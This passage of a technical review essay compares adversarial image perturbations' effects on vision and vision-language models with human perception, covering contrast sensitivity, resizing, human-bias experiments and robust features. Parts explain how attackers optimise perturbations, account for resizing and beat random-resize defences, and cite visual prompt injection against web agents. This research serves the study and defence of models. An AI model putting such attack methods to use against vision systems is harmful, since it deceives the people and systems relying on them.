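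Results are more mixed for ratings of whole pictures. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compared models' contrast ratings with human ones and found correlations of 0.86 for Qwen, 0.79 for Gemini, 0.54 for both Claude and Grok, and 0.14 for Intern. The published p-values imply that these correlations are based on only about seven pictures, too few to rank the models reliably.

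### Does the contrast sensitivity function predict weakness?

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues argue that a model's CSF shows at which frequencies it is most vulnerable. They tested this with photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes. In one experiment they weakened a single frequency band in each photograph, and in another they added noise to a single band. They set the strength so that the average change in pixel values was the same for every band. Accuracy fell most when they altered the frequencies at which the model's CSF peaked, and adding noise reduced it more than weakening a band did.

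The added noise was random, although the paper calls it "adversarial". Nobody optimised it against the model, so the experiment measures the effect of a typical disturbance in each frequency band, not of an attack. The detailed results cover only two models from one family, InternVL3 2B and 8B, which the researchers chose because their contrast sensitivity functions had a clear peak.

Even for random noise, the most harmful frequencies could be the ones that matter most for recognising the ten classes, whatever the model's threshold for faint patterns. Researchers could separate this explanation from one based on the CSF by using the same photographs to compare models whose CSFs peak at different frequencies. If the CSF matters, the most harmful band should shift with the peak.

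*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) used perturbations that were closer to real attacks. The researchers generated several candidate changes within a frequency band, queried the model with each, kept the one that moved its answer furthest and repeated this. High-frequency changes altered judgements of whether a picture was real or computer-generated, and middle-frequency changes made captions less informative. The attacks worked on five models from the Qwen and BLIP families. The researchers did not measure the models' contrast sensitivity functions (CSFs), so the results can't show whether the peak of a model's CSF predicts its most vulnerable frequency band.

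Whether a model shares human limits on contrast may also depend on what it is asked. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) analyses how a prompt spreads a model's attention over the image patches. Some prompts direct attention to the coarse layout and others to local detail, and the paper links this to robustness. A CSF measured by asking about patterns might therefore reveal little about how the model handles a question on the colour of a cup. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) gave a model extra features from separate frequency bands. Low frequencies alone generally made it less accurate, middle and high ones helped, and all three together worked best.

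### Average and worst-case sensitivity

On standard tests, most encoders are less sensitive to faint patterns than people are, and some show human-like masking. It is therefore puzzling that an optimised perturbation can change a model's answer at a contrast where a grating would have little effect.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that one feature of an encoder is a weighted sum of four pixel values, with weights w = (3, −1, −2, 2), and that a perturbation δ changes each pixel by exactly 1 up or down. The feature then changes by w · δ:

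| Perturbation δ | Description | Change in the feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | uniform brightening | 2 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | coarse stripe | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | fine stripe | 0 |
| random signs | noise | 4.2 (root-mean-square) |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | signs matched to the weights | 8 |

All these perturbations have the same budget. The last one has the largest effect because every pixel change moves the feature in the same direction, while in the others some of the changes cancel out. A white-box attacker can calculate the right sign for each pixel, whereas an experimenter with a fixed set of stripes would match those signs only by luck.

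With four pixels the matched perturbation is only about twice as effective as noise, but the advantage grows with the number of pixels. If n weights all have the same size |w|, the effects are

$$\text{random signs: } \sqrt{n}\;\varepsilon\,|w| \qquad\qquad \text{matched signs: } n\,\varepsilon\,|w|$$

A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, and the square root of 150,528 is about 388. A matched perturbation with a budget of 1/255 would therefore move the feature as far as random noise with a budget of 388/255, which is more than the range of pixel values. The factor of 388 is only illustrative, because real encoders are not simple weighted sums.

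The same reasoning applies to masking. An encoder could have one feature that responds to gratings and follows the human masking curve exactly, and a second whose weights cancel out for every grating in the test, as they do for the fine stripe in the example. Only the first feature would respond in the masking experiment, so the encoder's results would match human masking exactly. An attacker could still change the second feature without changing the first. Divisive normalisation would not prevent this if it divided both features by the same number, because their ratio would stay the same.

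The angle S may also miss changes that matter, because it weights all features equally while the language model may rely heavily on a few of them. A perturbation could turn the features by a small angle in a direction that greatly affects the answer.

In experiments, worst-case perturbations reduce the accuracy of multimodal models far more than average ones do. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared random and optimised perturbations with a budget of 4/255 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and three models built on it. On a test about small details in photographs, one of the three, LVR, answered 72 per cent of questions correctly with the original images, 64 per cent with random noise and 0.33 per cent with optimised perturbations. Across the four models and three tests, random noise lowered accuracy by 8 to 26 percentage points, while optimised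 perturbations reduced it to between 0.3 and 18 per cent.

Random noise therefore did some harm, although newer models may be less affected by it. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered 91.6 per cent of questions about scientific figures correctly, 91.3 per cent with added noise and 87.0 per cent at low contrast. Such results show how a model handles poor images, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle an attack.

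Human thresholds have the same limitation. They come from gratings, noise and other patterns that experimenters chose, and nobody can compute the most effective perturbation for a person as an attacker can for an open model. People may also be especially sensitive to some perturbations that no experiment has found. The comparison does rule out the idea that perturbations work because models are generally better than people at seeing faint contrast.

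### What resizing does to fine perturbations

Resizing also limits the fine detail available to a model, because many systems shrink large images before the encoder receives them. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) documents the resizing rules for seven current models. Recent Claude models receive a photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels at 2212 by 1659. Gemini 3.8 Flash behaves as if its default setting reduced the long side to between 2300 and 2600 pixels. OpenAI's default setting keeps the full size but rejects very large images, and its "high" setting would reduce the same photograph to 1824 by 1368.

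Vohra and Xu measured the effect by having models read five-character codes in black print. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read capitals 4.2 pixels high half the time in an image 1,024 pixels wide, but the capitals had to be 12 pixels high when the image was 8,000 pixels wide. The researchers also compared two of Claude's image size limits, one of which keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the other in the largest images. If shrinking were the only obstacle, the smallest readable text should differ by the same factor. It differed by factors of 1.73 and 1.78 in the two Claude models tested.

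Resizing removes detail from a perturbation in the same way. If it multiplies the image's width by r, the finest stripes that can survive are those that repeat every 2/r pixels in the original. For the photograph sent to Claude, r is 0.55, so the limit is about 3.6 pixels. Speckle that varies independently from pixel to pixel partly averages out, falling to roughly 55 per cent of its original strength, but stripes that repeat every 15 pixels keep nearly all their contrast.

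Many encoders in research models take images only 224 pixels wide. Shrinking a photograph from 1,000 pixels wide to this size removes detail finer than about 9 original pixels per cycle and reduces speckle to about 22 per cent of its strength. For a person viewing the original at 60 pixels per degree, this limit is 6.7 cycles per degree, not far above the frequencies that people see best. Resizing therefore removes most of a perturbation hidden in very fine detail, while a perturbation coarse enough to survive is easier for people to see. An attacker does not face this trade-off if the image is small enough to reach the encoder without being shrunk.

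An attacker who knows the resizing rule can allow for it. If A stands for the resizing step, the encoder receives

$$A(x + \delta) = Ax + A\delta$$

and the attacker can optimise δ for its effect after A, so that none of the budget goes on detail that A would remove. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar built the model's own image preparation into their white-box attack in this way, and at 4/255 it completely replaced the original object in 38 per cent of image pairs. They did not test whether their perturbations would survive any further rescaling.

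Unexpected resizing is a greater obstacle. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes random resizing and padding as a defence that can disrupt a perturbation while largely preserving what the image shows. Attackers can respond by optimising over several resized copies at once, as in *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026). This favours patterns that work at many scales over those that rely on the finest detail.

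Shrinking an image can also reveal content that a model misses at full size. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) reports images containing hidden text that models recovered only after the images were greatly shrunk. The effect was largest at 64 pixels and appeared in at most 10.7 per cent of images at 224 pixels and above.

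## Whether perturbations bias people towards the same answer

Contrast thresholds only show whether people and models register a faint pattern. To test whether the pattern means the same thing to both, researchers take a perturbation that makes networks answer "cat" and check whether it also moves people towards "cat". People see the real object so clearly that they almost always answer based on it. Researchers have therefore either given people too little time to see the object properly or asked a question that can't be answered from the object alone.

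### A glimpse followed by a mask

An attacker cannot compute how each pixel affects a person's answer, so Elsayed and colleagues treated people like a model whose internals are unknown. They optimised each perturbation on ten image classifiers together, in the hope that a change that fooled all ten would also affect a person. They combined the networks' probabilities for the target class y as

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y \mid x)\right)$$

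where P_k is the probability given by network k. This is a geometric mean, which one unconvinced network can pull down sharply. If there were only two networks and two classes, and the networks gave the target 90 and 1 per cent, their ordinary average would be 45.5 per cent but the combined probability only 23 per cent. The attack therefore had to find changes that every network responded to. For the choice between an animal's true class and the target, the researchers kept only images that fooled all ten.

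The artificial retina in front of each network blurred the image more with distance from the centre of gaze. The amount of blur was based on measurements of the macaque visual system, adjusted for a viewer 61 centimetres from a picture 14.2 degrees wide. This blur would have removed fine detail near the picture's edges, so adding such detail there would not have helped the optimisation.

Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten backward masks, which were high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. The short exposure makes people less accurate, and a weak influence is almost impossible to measure in someone who is nearly always right. Suppose the evidence for the correct class exceeds the evidence for the other by an average of x standard deviations, so that the proportion of correct answers is Φ(x), and a perturbation lowers x by 0.2. After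 a long look, with x = 3, accuracy would fall from 99.87 to 99.74 per cent. After a glimpse, with x = 0.7, it would fall from 75.8 to 69.1 per cent, a drop about 55 times as large.

Elsayed and colleagues also kept the exposure brief to give the brain little time to send signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones. This should make its processing more like that of the networks, in which signals only travel forward. The experiment cannot show whether limiting these feedback signals mattered, because a shorter exposure also lowers accuracy.

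In the main test, people chose between the true class and the target class, with perturbations of size ε = 32/255. The table shows how many people were less accurate on perturbed images than on the originals, and how many were less accurate on perturbed images than on images with the same perturbations turned upside down. Some people are counted in more than one row.

| Classes | People | Less accurate than with originals | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations |
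|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Veerabadran and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later reported that error rates differed by 4 to 9 percentage points between upright and flipped perturbations. The upright perturbations had a much larger effect on two networks that were not used in the optimisation, making them give the target class for 57 to 89 per cent of images.

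However, errors alone do not show that a perturbation biases people towards a particular answer. It might cover up the features that distinguish a cat from a dog without suggesting either, and a flipped copy would cover up different parts of the picture. When about 50 people classified the cats and dogs online with no time limit, they still made more errors with the upright perturbations (13.5 per cent) than with the flipped ones (8.9 per cent). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that covering up features may explain part of the original effect.

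*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels square, often made people misclassify the images even when they had enough time to look. But these errors are evidence of human bias only if people tend to choose the class that the perturbation was designed to suggest.

The test in which both options were wrong avoids this problem, because covering up parts of an aeroplane should not make people more likely to answer "dog" than "cat". The bias in that test was significant among quick answers but not slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may have been more confident when they answered quickly, perhaps because the perturbation had influenced them more.

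### Two versions of one picture

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller perturbations. They asked people, with no time limit, which of two altered versions of the same photograph looked more like a cat, for example.

The researchers optimised these perturbations on six classifiers, with budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Because participants used their own screens at whatever distance they liked, the researchers also optimised the perturbations to keep affecting the networks when the image was rotated, shrunk or shifted. This probably favoured coarser patterns, which people are more likely to see. The researchers again included a simulated retina, but it did not reliably increase human bias, which counts against their earlier suspicion that the retina was important.

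Three experiments used different pairs of images:

| The two versions | People | Average bias above 50% (95% interval) | Correlation with a separate network, image by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3–5 points | 0.13 |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5–7 points | 0.29 |
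| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5–7 points | 0.18 |

Cats and trucks are used here as examples of the classes. Each experiment had four conditions with different target classes, and people showed a bias above chance in every condition. The bias grew with the perturbation size, ε.

In the first design, the question makes sense to participants, but they might choose a cat picture as more cat-like simply because the perturbation had sharpened it. The mirrored control rules this out by giving both versions the same amount and kind of perturbation, although the two may not be equally noticeable. In the third design, the researchers sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, which a general preference for the sharper, cleaner or more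 distorted picture could not explain. This result is therefore the best evidence that the perturbations carried information about particular classes. However, participants had to answer an odd question, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat, when neither looks much like one.

The 52 per cent figure for ε = 2/255 comes from this third design. Each person made 96 choices, or about 24 at each budget if the trials were evenly divided. Someone who only guesses will typically score between 40 and 60 per cent on 24 trials, so a 2-point shift is undetectable in one person. But across 389 people and about 9,300 choices, chance would usually move the average by only about half a point.

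People's 52 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07, and the separate network's 85.3 per cent to about 1.5. Veerabadran and colleagues mention inattention as a minor reason for the gap, since people who do not look will score 50 per cent. It can only be minor, because if people were as susceptible as the network when they paid attention, they would have had to guess on 94 per cent of trials to average 52 per cent. The experiments also included trials with an obvious answer and stopped early for people who failed them.

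The correlations in the table measure how closely the images that most influenced people match those that most influenced a separate network. They are low, but each image's human score is based on only about 24 answers. Random variation in these scores weakens the correlations, so the true agreement is probably higher. The bias does not seem to come from a few unusual images, since the images' scores were close to normally distributed in almost all conditions.

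### Bias and visibility

Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible evidence that more conspicuous perturbations biased people more. They measured conspicuousness with MS-SSIM, a version of the similarity index SSIM that compares images at several scales. If people were noticing odd textures in smooth areas and interpreting them as fur or wheels, the most conspicuous perturbations should have had the most influence.

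This weakly suggests that pattern masking does not determine the size of the bias. Similarity scores can poorly predict what people notice in individual images, and with about 24 answers per image, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Visibility and bias also both increase with ε, so they are not entirely separate.

Perturbations looked more distorting in their intended position than when mirrored. This is more surprising, because masking might lead one to expect the opposite. Texture and edges hide a perturbation that follows the object's contours, while its mirror image will often land on smoother areas.

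One possible explanation is that a perturbation in its intended position changes the contours themselves. As in the earlier calculation for gravel, a perturbation a tenth as strong as the contour raises the average energy by only 1 per cent if the two are unrelated. If the perturbation reinforces the contour everywhere, the energy rises by 21 per cent:

$$\frac{(20+2)^2}{20^2} = 1.21$$

If the perturbation opposes the contour everywhere, the energy falls by 19 per cent. People may describe such changes as distortion because they alter the object instead of adding noise over it, but the study did not test this explanation.

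The result also means that mirroring or flipping a perturbation can change how distorted the finished picture looks as well as the perturbation's meaning, even though it preserves ε and the perturbation's own statistics. Veerabadran and colleagues found that participants had not based their "cat-like" choices on distortion, and their design with two target classes shows a bias that distortion could not explain. The 2018 study, which used upside-down perturbations as a control, had no comparable check, so some of the extra errors with upright perturbations could be due to greater distortion.

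### Edges and self-attention

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether perturbations from some types of network influence people more than others. They compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, with self-attention networks, which divide the image into patches and let distant patches influence each other directly. The networks had similar accuracy and were trained on the same data. With two target classes, people made the predicted choice on 51.5 per cent of trials with convolutional perturbations and 52.5 per cent with self-attention perturbations. This difference was not statistically significant.

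Another 396 people compared the two kinds of perturbation directly. Both versions of a photograph now had the same target, such as "cat", with ε = 16/255. People picked the self-attention version as looking more like the target 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

Edges may explain this. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along contours in the photograph, and people's preference for one version correlated weakly (0.16) with how much stronger its edges were. The self-attention network also relied somewhat more on shape. On test pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, its shape score was 46.9 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for the convolutional network.

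Veerabadran and colleagues read the preference as a sign that human vision is closer to self-attention networks. The size of the preference makes this doubtful. If people were responding only to information about cats, they should not find it easier to choose between two perturbations that both suggest a cat than between one that suggests a cat and one that suggests a truck. Yet the preference was several times as large as the bias in the experiment with two targets. The direct comparison allowed larger perturbations, but that might explain only part of the difference. People may have favoured the version with clearer structure, whatever the question. Asking which version looked more like an unrelated class would have tested this.

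### Guessing the machine's label

A separate debate concerns images that look obviously strange. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online and asked most of them to guess which label a machine had given each image. Many were fooling images, which are synthetic patterns, not based on photographs, that a network confidently labels as an object. For example, a network labelled an orange-yellow blob a "bagel".

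Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was usually between 80 and 98 per cent. For *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues went back to the data and calculated the average share of images on which people agreed with it:

| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
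| Fooling images | machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, "guess the machine's answer" | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images like television static | 8 images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
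| Photographs with a small altered patch | machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects with altered surfaces | machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

The two ways of counting give very different impressions of the tests with 48 labels. About 90 per cent of people beat chance, but none of the 335 agreed with the machine on even half of the images. Chance was one match in 48 images, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. Under this rule, people who guessed blindfolded would appear to agree 45 per cent of the time:

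$$P(\ge 2\ \text{matches}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(1\ \text{match}) = 26.4\% + 18.6\% = 45\%$$

The original measure answers the question of whether agreement exists. The average describes how much there is.

Agreement also varied greatly between images. Some, such as one of a chain-link fence, plainly depicted the object. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating labels that did not fit an obvious colour or shape. They chose ten of the images and gave each one three alternative labels that fitted about as well as the network's. For example, the network called an image with a fluorescent orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5 per cent of the time when they were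 competing labels. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The network, choosing from all 1,000 classes, was more than 99 per cent confident in its label.

The researchers chose the competing labels by their own judgement, and an attractive enough alternative can draw people away from a label that partly fits. But people would still easily choose "volcano" for a photograph of one. The result suggests that people saw a few features consistent with volcanoes, and that those features, or others that people ignored, determined the network's answer.

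Zhou and Firestone tried to address the same worry by offering the machine's second choice as the alternative. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network is nearly certain of its first choice, its second choice may not tempt people.

Zhou and Firestone also proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture. It predicts that people will tend to find that adversarial images resemble their target if a sensor like the eye can register the attack's pattern, the attack works across systems and transformations, and the system under attack recognises objects as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 fooling images that nearly all of ten networks labelled the same way. When people chose between the networks' label and competing labels, they picked the networks' label less often than chance. This counts against the idea that success on many networks makes an image meaningful to people,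 but it does not quite refute the conjecture, because some of the ten networks, such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet, recognise objects much worse than people do.

These findings provide little evidence about faint perturbations. Dujmović and colleagues used only fooling images in their new experiments. Zhou and Firestone's altered digits, patches and object surfaces started from recognisable things, but the changes were visible. Up to 14 per cent of a digit's pixels changed, and the patch in the corner of an image sometimes looked like a miniature of the target. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known perturbed image of a panda. Of the four studies, only those by Elsayed and colleagues and by Veerabadran and colleagues tested limited perturbations spread across natural photographs, and only Veerabadran's used size limits typical of attacks on models.

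### What a small bias implies about shared features

A simple model shows how much one can infer from 52 per cent. Suppose, as in the earlier example of weighted pixel sums, that a network's preference for "cat" changes by w · δ when a perturbation δ is added to the image, and a person's by v · δ. Let the person's weights be

$$v = s\left(\rho\, w + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; u\right)$$

where u is a pattern of weights unrelated to w, ρ is the overlap between person and network, and s is the person's overall sensitivity relative to the network's. The attacker optimises δ for w, so the contribution of u averages out over many images, leaving

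$$v\cdot\delta \approx s\,\rho\,(w\cdot\delta)$$

If people and networks shared none of the signals they use to tell classes apart, perturbations would push people towards the target as often as away from it. A reliable bias towards the target therefore shows that ρ is above zero, meaning that people and networks share some of these signals and use them in the same direction.

The size of the bias measures only the product of sensitivity and overlap, sρ. A person with full sensitivity and 5 per cent overlap would show the same bias as one with full overlap and 5 per cent of the sensitivity. The first person mostly uses different features from the network, while the second uses the same features but barely registers them, or lets the rest of the picture outweigh them.

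If the bias had grown in proportion to ε from 2 points at 2/255, it would have averaged 7.5 points over the four budgets, slightly more than the 5 to 7 measured. At 16/255, where people can see many perturbations, the bias towards the target was still much weaker than it is in networks. Failure to see the perturbation is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the effect is small. Low overlap and the strength of the original picture remain possible reasons.

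Menn and colleagues provide more direct evidence of shared features. They averaged the perturbations that 270 classifiers produced for the same photograph, which keeps what the networks share and cancels much of what is specific to each. When 48 people saw the averaged perturbations magnified and without the photograph, they chose the correct class out of 20 in 80.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing. Perturbations from a single network looked like noise. A test network identified the object in 5.5 per cent of these and 56 per cent of the averaged ones.

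People recognised the object from the original photograph in the perturbations because these untargeted attacks worked partly by weakening the object's own features, as with the inverted shark. People and networks evidently share those features. But recognising a shark in a magnified perturbation doesn't show that a faint perturbation would bias people towards another animal.

People and networks may respond to the same signal but put the boundary between two classes in different places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that perturbations could affect people even if human and network categories correspond only partly. They generated 1,008 images that pairs of classifiers labelled differently and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. All four classifiers had been trained to resist perturbations.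 Each agreed with people's individual choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted them with at least 85 per cent accuracy.

The average had to be about 50 per cent, because on every image exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with any given choice, but the design did not guarantee that all four would do equally badly. Seventeen other robust classifiers are a fairer comparison because they had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Partial overlap would produce this pattern, with agreement well above chance but well below the agreement among people.

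### The missing experiment with multimodal models

All these perturbations and synthetic images came from attacks on image classifiers. No published study appears to have used a multimodal model, or an encoder such as CLIP, to generate small perturbations and then measured how they bias people. The results with self-attention networks are the nearest evidence, since most current vision encoders also use self-attention. However, a network trained to choose among fixed labels may rely on different features from one trained to match pictures with captions.

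One observation about CLIP suggests that what people see in a perturbation does not always predict its effect. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations, single patterns that mislead CLIP's encoder when added to almost any image. Many of these patterns look like buildings to people, but CLIP's answers vary widely from image to image and are not consistently "building". The attack had no target class, so it was not designed to push CLIP towards one answer. Even so, a recognisable shape in a perturbation does not show that the shape itself misleads the model.

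*Visual Persuasion* (2026) compared people with multimodal models using edits that anyone can see. An image generator changed a picture's lighting, background or composition until models chose it over an alternative more often. In the first of three experiments with people, 64 participants made 1,920 comparisons and also chose the optimised pictures more often than the originals. This shows that people and models share some preferences about visible content, but both can favour a well-lit product without sharing any response to faint patterns.

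The design with two target classes would work unchanged with multimodal models. Researchers could use a model's encoder to perturb a photograph towards "cat" and towards "truck", then ask people which version looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. They would need about 4,900 choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias of 2 percentage points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, or more if people differed in how strongly they responded.

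## Which features robust models share with people

A reliable bias in people's choices shows that part of a perturbation has the same meaning for people and networks, but it doesn't show what else the perturbation contains. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of it consists of patterns that help predict labels, even in new photographs, but that people do not rely on. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns to use any pattern that helps, whether or not a person could see it.

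### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. Suppose that there are two classes, with the label y equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that f has an average of zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

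It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

For example, a feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker might be able to shift it by 0.1. Its worst-case average is 0.9, so it is robust. Another feature might add up many faint pixel differences and average only 0.5 in the right direction, while the attacker can shift it by 2. This feature is useful, but it is not robust because its worst-case average is −1.5, which points to the wrong class.

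The definitions of robust and non-robust features do not mention human vision. A blue background helps to identify aeroplanes and survives small pixel changes, so it is a robust feature, yet people can recognise an aeroplane in a hangar without it. The claim that people cannot interpret non-robust features is separate and rests mainly on the fact that perturbations from ordinary networks look like noise.

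### Training on relabelled images

To show that perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they chose a target class, perturbed the photograph slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A picture of a dog perturbed slightly towards "cat" now had the label "cat", and to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

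They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs, where guessing would give about 10 or 11 per cent.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
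| Perturbed, with the target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible object is unrelated to the new label, so the classifier has to learn from the perturbations. A fixed rule might relabel every dog as "cat" and every cat as "deer". The visible object then predicts the new label perfectly, but a classifier that relied on it would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. An accuracy of 43.7 per cent therefore means that the classifier learned a good deal from the perturbations even though it could have used the objects.

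The random version has a weakness, because Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88 per cent. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain how this can happen. If a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, random relabelling brings its average link with the new label to zero. A perturbation that shifts the feature by 0.1 towards the target then creates a weak but consistent link. The fixed rule prevents this because the feature still strongly indicates the original class, and a shift of 0.1 is too small to outweigh that.

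Another objection is that a non-robust feature could be a robust one with something useless added, such as furriness plus a pixel pattern that never occurs in photographs. An attacker could reverse this feature by changing only the pixel pattern. If so, a classifier trained with the fixed rule would link real furriness with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs, but it did not fail.

The experiment also suggests why perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network, including a ResNet-50, on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the types that learned most from these images, as one would expect if those types pick up non-robust features similar to the ResNet-50's.

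### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied by building perturbations from which a new classifier learns almost nothing useful. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} L(f_k, x, y)$$

where L is the error of a classifier on image x for a given label. The first term pushes the classifier under attack, f, towards the target class t. The second keeps ten other classifiers, trained separately on the same data, at the true class y. The result is a perturbation that exploits a weakness of f alone. The budget was 8/255, and the relabelling moved every class to the next one on the list.

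| Result on CIFAR-10 | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the classifier under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transferred to a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelled training: gave ordinary photographs their true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelled training: gave ordinary photographs the next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A classifier trained on Nakkiran's images thus learned from the visible objects and their wrong labels. Even with the standard attack, the objects had more influence than the perturbations. The perturbations had more influence when the attack limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. The classifier then predicted the true class 33.2 per cent of the time and the shifted class 27.3 per cent. The strength of the original result therefore depends on the attack.

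Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with noise in the pixels and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. Small changes reversed the network's answer on almost every test image, although a simple rule would withstand changes 90 times as large. The images had no subtle features to exploit, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist and say they never meant to deny it. They point out that perturbations without useful features also failed to transfer, which strengthens the link between useful features and transfer.

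*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction between perturbations that use non-robust features and those that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one trained network. People would have no reason to respond to such a blind spot, even if they saw the perturbation clearly.

Non-robust features may also be less general than the relabelling experiment suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made CIFAR-10 images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One method used labels, and the others had the network match altered copies of a picture, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. Even with the least favourable method, training on the robust images gave 79 per cent of the accuracy of training on natural images, compared with 31 per cent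 for the non-robust images.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, since the features people use should help under any training method. But a pattern that predicts labels in new photographs is informative, even if models learn it only when trained with labels. The result matters more as a warning against assuming that multimodal models share the non-robust features of ordinary classifiers. CLIP may not share them, because its training is more like matching altered copies of an image than training on fixed labels.

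A feature can look meaningless and still be related to what people see. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with meaningful ones, while others respond to quirks of the dataset that are independent of any robust feature.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training perturbs each training image to make the network's error as large as possible within a budget, then adjusts the network to reduce that error:

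$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. A feature that the attacker can reverse now does more harm than good, so the network learns to rely on it less. To change the network's answer, a perturbation has to alter the features that remain, and these tend to be visible parts of objects, such as ears, fur or wings.

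Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case in which the images of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. An ordinary classifier gives each direction of change a weight of m/v, where m is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to the average of either class, and v is the variance within a class. Adversarial training keeps m but replaces v with

$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + c + \sqrt{c\,v + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

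where c grows with the attacker's budget. The table applies this to two directions, with c = 1 and other values chosen for illustration.

| Direction | m | v | Ordinary weight | Weight after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Fine grain | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.09 |

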